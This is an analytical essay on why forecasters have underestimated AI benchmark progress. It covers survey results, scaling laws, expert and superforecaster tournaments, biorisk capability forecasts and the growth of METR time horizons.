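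Some forecasters know they are prone to this mistake. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland discusses whether AI will help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous math problems. He mentions Moravec's paradox, the observation that AI may excel at things people find hard and struggle with things they find trivial. He says a problem that seemed extremely hard to him might be relatively easy for a system with enormous computing power, and that he had to keep this bias from affecting his forecast too much. He gave a 40% chance by 2030, while the panel's experts and superforecasters typically gave about 20%.

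Mayland understands compounding. Self-driving cars provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips in late 2024, and he forecast 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030, which is almost exactly a doubling every year. If a forecaster like him underpredicts progress on a benchmark, it is more likely because he overestimated its difficulty than because he assumed linear growth.

People also judge AI by human standards in other situations. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants made decisions and predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. Their average predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. The experiment was about choices, not difficulty, so it supports the idea only by analogy.

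Judging by difficulty can also make a forecast too high. An analyst at Epoch AI thought 75% would have been a reasonable forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025. About a quarter of its problems are undergraduate level and half are graduate level, and he expected models to solve most of both. The best score was 40.7%. He concluded that these difficulty levels don't cleanly separate what models can and can't solve, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument.

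### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Some of the most direct evidence comes from the AI Digest survey, because some respondents explained their forecasts. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, respondents forecast the best scores on five benchmarks by the end of 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*).

| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
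|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition problems | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2%, then 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |

The third column lists the scores that the organisers showed respondents. On RE-Bench, the code that the model starts with scores 0 and a strong expert solution scores 1.

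The respondents were self-selected and expected fast progress. Three-quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that very advanced AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. People with these views would not readily dismiss a benchmark as too hard for AI, so if some of them did, the habit is probably more common among other forecasters.

Respondents seem to have anchored on how hard the test looked when they forecast Cybench scores. The benchmark has 40 problems from professional hacking competitions, and the fastest human teams took between 2 minutes and almost 25 hours to solve each one. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points, but the actual gain was 47. Epoch AI read the explanations and found that many respondents had cited the benchmark's difficulty instead of extending the existing trend. It wasn't clear how they got from that difficulty to a number.

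Many respondents also expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, because evidence of strong hacking ability would attract scrutiny. This mistake about what companies would report could lower someone's forecast even if they judged the technology perfectly.

On SWE-bench Verified, where the median forecast was too high, some respondents argued that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of an S-curve, so they forecast scores near 90%. Others pointed out that companies trained their models specifically for this test. Both arguments were sensible, and Epoch AI was slightly puzzled that scores hadn't risen further. The scenario *AI 2027* was too high by more. It predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Lifland worked on both the scenario and the survey, so the two forecasts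 came from overlapping groups of people.

Forecasters' explanations of their RE-Bench predictions suggest that those who used a trend were more accurate. Those who predicted scores between 0.9 and 1.2 relied more on past rates of improvement, and the result, 1.13, was in that range. Many who predicted higher scores expected companies to optimise heavily for such tasks. Those who predicted scores below 0.9 gave little reasoning, and one called their forecast a naive guess. A few people predicted more than 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores on the seven tasks, probably because they hadn't considered that there was a maximum. The result is approximate because it comes from a test of Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the tasks.

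The median OSWorld forecast of 60% was almost 13 points too low, but anchoring doesn't seem to explain the miss, because the forecast was higher than the earlier trend implied. The best score had risen from about 12% in April 2024 to 24.5% by the end of that year. Extending that trend to the end of 2025 gives about 43% with a straight line and about 54% with an S-curve.

How hard the tasks are for humans can't explain the low OSWorld forecasts either. A typical task is adding page numbers to a document. Computer science students completed 72% of the tasks and needed about two minutes for each. Respondents with low forecasts judged by what was hard for AI, arguing that the tasks required a model to understand images as well as text, which was difficult for language models. Epoch AI thinks they overstated the problem, because a model can do many of the tasks without looking at the screen. The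 benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, so scores from before and after aren't strictly comparable.

Respondents could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On OSWorld, 86% of these ranges contained it, so the miss was within the uncertainty they had expressed. On Cybench, only 70% did.

A forecaster's general outlook may matter more than any impression of a particular test. People who expected very advanced AI before 2030 tended to give higher forecasts across the benchmarks, but they were no more accurate overall. Someone who expects fast progress on every test will look perceptive on the ones that others underestimated and rash on the rest. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the organisation's own staff did particularly well on Cybench compared with other respondents. They did worst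 on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they predicted too much progress.

### AI company revenue

The respondents' most striking error was about revenue, not test scores. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion.

The organisers gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion and listed some earlier reports, which put the total at about $1.7 billion in late 2023 if xAI counts as zero. Adding the same amount every year would give about $8 billion at the end of 2025. That is somewhat low, because OpenAI's share of the starting figure was from August 2024 and growth had therefore been faster. Dating the whole $4.7 billion to August raises the straight-line projection to about $11 billion, and the median forecast was still well above that.

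Many respondents said they had multiplied current revenue by two or three. Someone with a good grasp of exponential growth would also multiply, but revenue grew faster than they assumed. Epoch AI puts the correct figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion, which means revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, forecast about $17 billion. She writes on Planned Obsolescence that she at first blamed her error on misreading the question as asking for total revenue in 2025. She then realised that she must have multiplied the organisers' starting figure by the growth she thought appropriate, which would have given the same number however she read the question.

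The outdated starting figure explains part of the error. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure respondents saw. Starting from $6.4 billion, the same multiple would have given about $22 billion and cut the $14 billion error by about $6 billion. The rest of the error came from respondents choosing too low a multiple.

Anchoring could explain that choice too. The organisers mentioned that OpenAI expected $11.6 billion of revenue in 2025, and pointed out that its annualised revenue at the end of the year would have to be higher. A respondent who started from $11.6 billion and added a few billion for the other two companies would have reached about $16 billion. Most of the explanations were too vague to show whether anyone reasoned this way.

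This forecast is evidence against linear extrapolation, but it can't show that the respondents would have compounded correctly over a longer period. Someone who triples a dollar figure for the first year might still expect it to rise by only the same dollar amount each year after that.

### The hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro covered a longer period. The benchmark's problems come from programming contests, and *hard* means a difficulty rating above 3,000, a level beyond 99.9% of contestants, according to PPC Land's *New benchmark reveals AI coding limitations despite industry claims*. When *LiveCodeBench Pro* introduced the benchmark, the best model solved none of the hard problems without external tools.

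According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert predicted a score of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030, and GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

The reader who objected to the small test set added that, when the panel received the question, the top four models had each solved one of the 15 problems, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five (33%), only two more than those four models combined. The objection is a good reason not to treat 33% as a precise measure of ability. Still, a model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of 15 problems only about one time in twenty, so the forecast for 2026 was probably too low.

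Unlike most of the AI Digest forecasts, these two were below a straight line. The best models were at 7%, and the median expert expected them to gain another 7 points in about a year. At 7 points a year, the score would reach about 42% by the end of 2030, and an S-curve with the same initial gain would reach about 80%. The median expert's forecast of 33% implies that the yearly gain would shrink to less than 5 points while two-thirds of the problems were still unsolved.

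Anchoring on the very low current score and the label "hard" fits such a forecast better than exponential growth bias does. But the experts may have been cautious because the benchmark's maintainers keep adding new problems, which could be harder for models than the old ones. The panel also disagreed widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

### Virology on paper and in the laboratory

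Experts sometimes misjudge what AI can already do. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The median respondent expected this after 2030, but the researchers found that models had already reached that level. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 matched a group of top-performing virologists in April 2025, within months of the survey.

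The test was the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems with complex laboratory procedures. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8%. Because experts find the test so hard, a model can match them while getting most of the questions wrong. The top team would have scored above the average expert, but the same reasoning applies. A forecaster who inferred slow progress from the difficulty of the questions would have overlooked that this difficulty also lowers the expert score a model has to match.

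The virology forecast is weak evidence of how people extend trends. The researchers tested the virologists' teams only after collecting the forecasts, so the respondents had to guess what score the AI would need. An expert who didn't know how good current models were could have been wrong by years without misjudging growth.

The AI Digest's respondents made a related error. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high in 2025, and it did. OpenAI's rules allowed this if a model either helped an expert develop a new kind of threat or gave meaningful help to someone with only basic training. Epoch AI reports that many respondents argued that new kinds of threat would be hard to develop. They were apparently right, but meaningful help to someone with basic training was enough for the higher rating.

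Biologists have also made the opposite mistake. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes forecasts of a randomised trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, with or without help from AI models.

| | Novices with internet only | Novices with internet and AI |
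|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists gave the highest forecasts for the group with AI, whereas they should have given the lowest if expertise in a difficult subject generally made people doubt AI. But there were only 17 virologists, and it could be due to chance that their forecasts were higher than the other forecasters'. The virologists also expected far too many novices to succeed without AI, so they seem to have underestimated how hard the work is for a beginner.

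The trial measured what people can do with AI's help, which depends on much more than a model's test score, so its results don't contradict the claim that forecasters underestimate benchmark progress. But they are evidence against the idea that experts are pessimistic about AI whenever the subject is difficult.

### Whether the figures on display held forecasts down

A participant in the Hypermind contest suspected that the forecasting site had caused some anchoring. He recalled that it plotted current scores next to the questions, and he thought this probably lowered the forecasts of poorly informed participants. He may have been right about the first year, since the crowd's forecast for MATH was only 5.8 points above the record at the time, which was about 7%. But the same people saw the same record when they predicted 52% for 2025, so the display can't have kept their longer-range forecasts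 near 7%.

The AI Digest survey accidentally tested his suspicion, because the organisers gave respondents some misleading starting figures. Binksmith and colleagues gave the Cybench record as 35%, unaware that the US government's AI safety institute had found that OpenAI's o1 scored 45%. The forecasts were 20 points too low. On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents started from OpenAI's figure of 72% for o3, which didn't count because the model had been allowed five attempts at each problem. The best valid score at the end of December was 62%, and the forecasts were too high.

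The errors are in the same direction as the mistakes in the starting figures, as we would expect from anchoring. But a wrong starting figure skews any forecast based on it, whatever the method. If the median respondent on Cybench had known the true record of 45% and still expected a gain of 27 points, the forecast would have been 72%, halving the error. An S-curve forecast that multiplied the odds of success by the same factor as before would have given 71%. The incorrect starting figure of 35% may therefore explain up to half of the miss on Cybench without any bias in the respondents.

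The jump in the FrontierMath record when OpenAI announced o3 is a better test because it came while the survey was still open. According to the AI Futures Project, 138 of the 413 people on the survey's leaderboard forecast before the announcement and 275 afterwards.

| | Best score at the time | Median forecast for the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before o3 | 2% | about 10% |
| After o3 | 24% | about 50% |
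| Result | | 40.7% |

The forecasts in the table are approximate. Epoch AI reports that the median was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high afterwards.

The earlier group forecast scores close to the current one at the time, and o3 passed their median forecast for the end of 2025 by the end of 2024. They had no trend to extend because the benchmark was only a few weeks old. Their forecasts look like anchoring, although people who didn't expect a sudden jump would have given similar ones.

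When the current score rose by 22 points, the median forecast rose by about 40. In the simple anchoring formula, the forecast can't rise by more than the starting score does, so the respondents must also have changed their minds about how fast models were improving. A forecaster who kept multiplying the odds of success by the same factor would have moved even further, from about 10% to more than 60%. The comparison is imperfect because different people answered before and after the announcement, and the later group may have followed AI news more or less closely than the earlier one.

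Respondents did not stay near the current figure when predicting public concern about AI, although doing so would have worked well. They were shown that less than 0.5% of Americans in 2024 named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The median respondent expected this to reach 2% by the end of 2025, but it reached only about 0.6%. Epoch AI suspects that people just picked a round number.

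A proper test would randomly assign forecasters to see different information about the same benchmark. Some would see only the current score, some would also see earlier scores, and some would see example problems. If the past trend did not change their forecasts but harder-looking examples lowered them, anchoring would be the better explanation. If their forecasts matched the last yearly gain regardless of the examples, they would be extending a straight line. In the existing records, forecasters saw the score, the trend and the difficulty together, and most never explained which they had used.

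## Knowledge of scaling results

By 2020, AI researchers could use scaling laws to predict part of a new model's improvement before training it. Past scores alone can't show how good the next model will be, so forecasters who didn't know or trust these laws had little reason to expect steady gains on a test that current models failed.

If forecasts were too low because forecasters didn't know the scaling results, those who knew them should have done better, and the errors should have shrunk as the knowledge spread. The mistake would then be about AI research, and even a forecaster who calculated exponential growth correctly could make it.

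### What the scaling laws established

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text. Its error is low if it gives a high probability to what actually comes next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that this error falls smoothly as models get larger, learn from more text and use more computation. For a model that makes the best use of its training compute C, the error is proportional to:

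C^(−0.05)

Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the error by 11%. Since training compute has grown about fivefold a year, the error should fall by about 8% a year.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind refined the formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). With N parameters and D pieces of training text, they estimated:

error = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

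The first term is the minimum error, which no amount of training can remove. The formula implied that companies had been building models too large for the amount of text they were trained on. To show this, the team trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, using nearly as much computation. The formula gives an error of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla.

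Chinchilla's error in predicting text was only 3% lower than Gopher's, yet it scored 67.5% on MMLU and Gopher scored 60%. Scaling laws predict this error, but converting it into a test score takes a second, less certain step. Forecasters also have to guess how much compute companies will use. In 2022 most of them expected far too little spending on training, so even a perfect scaling law would have given them scores that were too low.

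Knowing the scaling laws would have prevented only part of the misses in the first Hypermind round. The contest used Chinchilla's 67.5% as the MMLU record for June 2022, about 10 points above the crowd's forecast of 57.1%. Gopher's score, which DeepMind published in December 2021, was only 3 points above the forecast. Most of the MMLU miss therefore came from a finding about training that nobody had published when the crowd made its forecast.

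Research on scaling suggested that progress on MATH would be slow. The benchmark's creators tested models of several sizes and found that accuracy was "increasing very slowly with model size". According to Planned Obsolescence, they concluded that if this continued, substantial progress would require better algorithms as well as larger models. They were right about the effect of size, since even the largest PaLM model scored only 8.8% before its mathematical training. Someone who relied only on the scaling results in 2021 could have forecast about 9%, which is further from the actual result than the crowd's 12.7%.

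### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a comparison between people who worked on a subject and skilled forecasters who mostly did not. Both groups made their forecasts more than two years after the first scaling laws for language models. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities they gave to what later happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
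|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four questions, giving the actual outcomes two to four times as much probability. If the questions had been independent, the four outcomes together would have been about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. They were not independent, because better language models helped on all of them, but the experts' forecasts were clearly better.

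A probability of 21.4% for a test score isn't necessarily a bad forecast. A forecaster who divides the possible scores into five equally likely ranges gives 20% to whichever range turns out to be right. The Olympiad forecasts are harder to defend. Planned Obsolescence reports that several systems earned a perfect 42 out of 42 at the 2026 Olympiad, a year after AI reached gold-medal level. But the scaling laws of 2022 would have been little help in forecasting Olympiad results, because the successful systems depended heavily on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan's and Hoffmann's formulas don't cover.

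Steinhardt says the tournament's MATH and MMLU forecasts were for 2024, while the Forecasting Research Institute gives the date as June 2025 in a post. The date affects how large the misses were but not which group was closer, because both groups answered the same questions.

Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, though other accounts swap the two figures. Many of the experts specialised in subjects other than AI, such as nuclear weapons or pandemics. Only five AI experts answered the question about artificial general intelligence, and nine predicted when an advanced AI system would arrive. If similar numbers of AI experts answered the benchmark questions, one or two well-informed people could account for much of the experts' lead.

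It's also unclear how much the experts knew about scaling. One superforecaster who took part noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and thought the organisers had chosen experts who had a respectable publication on one of the risks. A reader of the results pointed out that 42% of the experts had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Rapid AI progress is a common topic in that movement. Experts who attended may have learned about scaling laws there, or may simply have expected fast progress on everything, and either would have helped them on these four questions.

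Other kinds of selection probably made the two groups more alike. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, a research director at the institute, said that three superforecasters declined to take part because they didn't think the risks were real. He added that some of the most worried experts may have preferred to spend the time reducing them. If so, the tournament understates how far apart superforecasters and experts were.

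### Doubting the scaling laws

The written arguments suggest that many superforecasters had heard of scaling laws but doubted they would continue. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the participants who were less worried about AI were more confident that something, such as regulation or limits on data, would slow the scaling laws. Hadshar, summarizing the teams' reasoning, wrote that some forecasters expected scaling laws to hold, while others thought AI would need new breakthroughs or would run out of training data.

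These arguments were mostly about AI decades from now, so they may not have affected forecasts of test scores in 2024. But they change the explanation, because someone who knows about scaling laws and expects them to fail has made a judgement about how long a trend will last, rather than lacking information. The forecasters who calculated the growth in training costs and then rejected it made a similar judgement.

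Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that superforecasters and experts barely changed each other's views in four months of discussion, despite rewards for good arguments. The spread of superforecasters' estimates for the date of advanced AI fell by 38%, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35%. The superforecasters' final median was 2060, compared with 2046 for the AI experts. If the superforecasters had only lacked information, the discussion should have brought their forecasts closer to the experts'.

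This is only indirect evidence about benchmarks, because the organisers had too little data to measure persuasion on the short-term questions. The quality of the discussion also varied. One participant said only about a third of his group joined in, and the organisers seemed to have counted him as a superforecaster although he wasn't one.

The experts' arguments may have had so little effect because superforecasters tend to favour the status quo. They earned their reputation on geopolitical questions over a year or two, where expecting little change is often right. Predictions about AI also had a long history of failure, and some teams cited the inventor Ray Kurzweil's mistakes. The superforecaster who had noticed the lack of machine-learning expertise found that many of his colleagues suspected the recent progress was more of the same hype. He couldn't get them to look closely enough at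 the technology to see why he disagreed.

Expecting little change did work well in the tournament as a whole. Individual forecasters failed to beat either an algorithm that predicted no change or the one that continued current trends. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that these combined forecasts beat the no-change algorithm, but no evidence that they beat the trend algorithm.

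The success of the no-change algorithm shows how little the AI questions affected the overall result. Applied to MATH in October 2022, it would have predicted a score of about 50%, but the record reached 94.8% by the end of 2024, according to Barnett's Metaculus question *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025* (2021). The algorithm's accuracy on the tournament's many questions about rare events and slow-moving quantities must have offset such errors. For the same reason, superforecasters and domain experts could have almost identical accuracy overall even though the experts did much better on AI.

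Superforecasters don't always favour the status quo, though. In the same tournament, they expected much more progress in climate technology than occurred, and they expected AI to write three New York Times bestsellers by 2050. They were cautious mainly about how soon AI would improve.

### What forecasters learned from the first miss

The tournament's first forecasts were due around the time Google published Minerva's result, and the superforecasters later raised their MATH forecasts. One participant cited the inaccurate MATH forecasts in Steinhardt's contest and wrote, "I take that as a warning to not underestimate future progress".

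This was a sensible reaction, but it required no knowledge of scaling. Someone whose forecasts had been far too low could do better the next time just by raising all of them. We need to see how people arrived at their numbers to show that knowledge of scaling helped.

Steinhardt published the reasoning behind his fairly accurate predictions for June 2023. For the MATH benchmark, he listed several possible sources of improvement and estimated how much each might add. He found it easy to imagine a total gain of 14 points, including about 6 from a larger and better-trained model. The record rose by about 19 points, to 69.6%, when researchers at OpenAI adapted GPT-4 to mathematics. Steinhardt thought part of the gain came from training the model to write its solutions step by step.

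One of Steinhardt's mistakes was to estimate the benefit of a larger model as if it would be trained on the same amount of text, although larger models are usually trained on more. A few months earlier, Hoffmann and colleagues had published their formula, which treats model size and amount of text separately. Steinhardt later estimated the effect of this mistake at about two percentage points, so a careful forecaster could misapply the scaling results and still make only a small error.

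Scale mattered more on MMLU. Steinhardt expected most of the gain to come from general improvements in language models. After GPT-4 scored 86.4%, he concluded that scaling up had been the main cause and that he had probably underestimated its effect slightly.

The Hypermind crowd did much worse on the same question. In July 2022, its median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%. Steinhardt calculated that someone could reach 74.2% just by combining the methods behind Minerva and Chinchilla, and he publicly warned that the crowd's forecast looked too low. The crowd had until mid-August to respond and could also read his predictions. GPT-4's score still fell far outside the range the crowd considered likely.

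This is the strongest evidence that unfamiliarity with AI research lowered forecasts. The crowd expected less from a year of progress than existing methods could probably already achieve, so its forecast would have been too low even with no further progress. On MATH, the crowd did better than Steinhardt, because its range was narrower than his and still contained the result. The crowd therefore had trouble on the benchmark where general scaling mattered more. Two benchmarks are too few to establish a pattern, though, and some of the crowd's forecasts may have been out of date.

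### How well the groups compared in 2023

After the 2023 results, Steinhardt ranked Metaculus's forecasts about level with his own, followed by those of the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and Hypermind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites his experiment as evidence that machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year while superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

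The evidence for the ranking is weaker than the summary above implies. The tournament had no questions about 2023, so Steinhardt compared its forecasts for 2024 with Metaculus users' forecasts for the same year, as they stood in August 2023. He assumed the Metaculus users would be more accurate because they had another year of information.

| Benchmark | Chance of exceeding the superforecasters' 95th percentile | Chance of exceeding the AI experts' 95th percentile |
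|---|---|---|
| MATH | 25% | 15% |
| MMLU | 50% | 30% |

Each group had given outcomes above its own 95th percentile only a 5% chance. By this measure, both groups' forecasts were too low or too narrow, and the superforecasters' were worse.

The later MATH record allows a more direct check. The AI experts' median forecast for 2024 was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%. The record reached 94.8% by the end of the year, almost the top of their range. Steinhardt's median was similar, at 80.7%, but his 95th percentile was 97.5%. Knowing about AI seems to have brought the experts' median close to his, but he credited his wider range to practice in judging uncertainty, a skill unrelated to scaling laws.

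It's also unclear whether machine-learning researchers' forecasts improved between 2021 and 2022. Steinhardt judged his colleagues' views in the first year from informal conversations, whereas the later forecasts were written down and carried small rewards for accuracy. He suspected that the extra effort explained some of the improvement. Researchers who volunteer to make forecasts may also be better at it than their colleagues. The tournament's AI experts may have known about Minerva when they made their first forecasts.

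Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, so its first-place ranking doesn't fit a simple division between experts and everyone else. Its users expected slightly more progress than Steinhardt did, and he judged their forecasts slightly better than his own. Many of them may have followed AI research closely, but nobody tested what they knew.

An earlier round of AI questions on Metaculus also suggests that informed forecasters did better. The participants in late 2019 and early 2020 were a mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts. Prieto reports an average log score of 1.77 on 11 numerical questions, compared with 0.70 in the later AI progress tournament. The earlier questions were different and may have been easier. Knowledge of scaling laws can't explain much of the advantage, because Kaplan and colleagues didn't publish theirs until January 2020, so if the experts helped, it was mainly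 through other knowledge of the field.

### The AI Impacts surveys

A larger group of researchers made predictions in surveys by AI Impacts, an organisation that studies the future of AI. Katja Grace, who leads the project, asked people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, when AI would reach various milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* gives response rates of 21% in 2016 and 17% in 2022. The 2022 survey used the same questions, but only 45 of its 740 respondents had also answered the 2016 survey.

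The researchers' 2016 forecasts were fairly accurate. According to Planned Obsolescence, AI progressed more slowly than they expected in games and robotics, and more quickly in language, including programming. A general inability to imagine rapid growth doesn't easily explain errors in both directions. The errors are consistent with researchers failing to foresee how much language models would gain from scale, although the scaling laws for these models didn't exist yet.

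Milestones are harder to judge than test scores, so any count of forecasting errors is approximate. In the discussion of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*, readers disagreed about whether ChatGPT could translate as well as bilingual people. They also disagreed about whether AI had won at the video game StarCraft, since DeepMind's program could beat 99.8% of players but not the champions.

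The 2022 survey fits less well with the claim that knowledge of scaling protected people from low forecasts. It took place more than two years after Kaplan and colleagues' paper and a few months before ChatGPT's release. Respondents expected it to be years before AI could write an essay for a high-school history class, or answer factual questions better than an expert when the answers were easy to find online. Within months of the survey, ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do both.

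*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the date by which the researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Scaling laws were already known by 2023, so seeing a capable new product, ChatGPT, probably changed more minds than reading that prediction error fell smoothly with compute.

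One reply is that most machine-learning researchers don't work on language models. Researchers can publish a NeurIPS paper on robot control or statistical theory without having studied scaling laws, let alone having worked out what they implied for essay writing. Response rates were also low, so the views of the researchers who didn't respond are unknown.

This reply doesn't easily apply to Steinhardt. He knew the field well in 2021 and had the impression that he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. Even so, he expected less progress on MATH than the Hypermind crowd did. The scaling results available then gave him no strong reason to expect more, because larger models had scored barely higher on MATH than smaller ones.

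A fair test of the explanation would have to measure researchers' belief in the scaling laws separately from their forecasts of progress. If a forecast that was too low is itself taken as proof that a researcher didn't really believe the laws, then no low forecast can count against the explanation. Belief could be measured, for instance, by asking people to predict a future model's error from its training compute before they predict its test score. Those who got the error right but gave scores that were too low would have known the scaling law and gone wrong in predicting the score from the error.

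Almost all AI experts must have known by the time of the later forecasts that larger training runs had brought large gains, but the accuracy of those forecasts was still mixed. Epoch AI found that respondents to AI Digest's survey came close on several benchmarks for 2025. The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, however, underpredicted performance on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro.

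## Forecasts that assumed exponential growth and still fell short

Some forecasters have correctly compounded an exponential growth rate for AI and still made forecasts that were too low. The clearest examples involve METR's time horizons. METR publishes a doubling time for these horizons, so anyone can extend the trend by simple multiplication.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. For most tasks, it pays professionals with about five years' experience to work as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are mainly problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check.

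An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results to find the task length at which the agent has a 50% or 80% chance of success. The 80% horizon is shorter because it demands more reliability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the 80% horizon was about a fifth of the 50% horizon and grew at a similar rate.

A two-hour horizon measures how hard tasks are by how long they take people. The AI usually works several times faster. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time and had mixed results on the rest.

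Unlike a percentage score, a time horizon has no fixed maximum, but measuring longer horizons requires longer tasks, which are in short supply. When METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

### From seven months to less than four

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time, which give more weight to recent models, are much shorter. METR (2026) published several in January, after enlarging its task set from 170 to 228 tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months for the November update by Kinniment and colleagues.

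| Estimate published | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026 | Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | Recent models | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Some of the apparent speed-up comes from METR's switch to a new set of tasks. On the new set, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which makes the trend between them steeper. But the old tasks also showed faster growth among recent models, with a doubling time of 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024.

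In early 2026, a forecaster who wanted to extend the exponential still had to choose between the long-run rate and the recent one. There were good reasons to choose the long-run rate, since it rested on more models and the recent rate could have been temporary. The post *METR Time Horizons* accepted that horizons were growing about tenfold a year but expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning and couldn't keep doing so once it made up a sizeable share of their computing budget.

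### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made her forecast on 14 January 2026. The longest 50% horizon at the time was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in late November. Cotra calculated that if the long-run trend continued, the record would be somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because growth might recently have sped up, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

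The table shows the forecasts she would have made with other methods, starting from five hours in late November 2025. The straight-line forecast extends the rise over the previous nine months, from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to five hours.

| Method | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 11 hours |
| Doubling every 7 months | 18 hours |
| Cotra's median | 24 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days | 42 hours |
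| Doubling every 89 days | 115 hours |

Her forecast was more than twice the straight-line projection and implied a doubling time of just under six months, so she didn't neglect compounding. Most of the spread in the table comes from the choice of doubling time.

In February, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Under Cotra's forecast of growth to 24 hours, a model would have reached 12 hours in early July. She concluded that her forecast was much too conservative and guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

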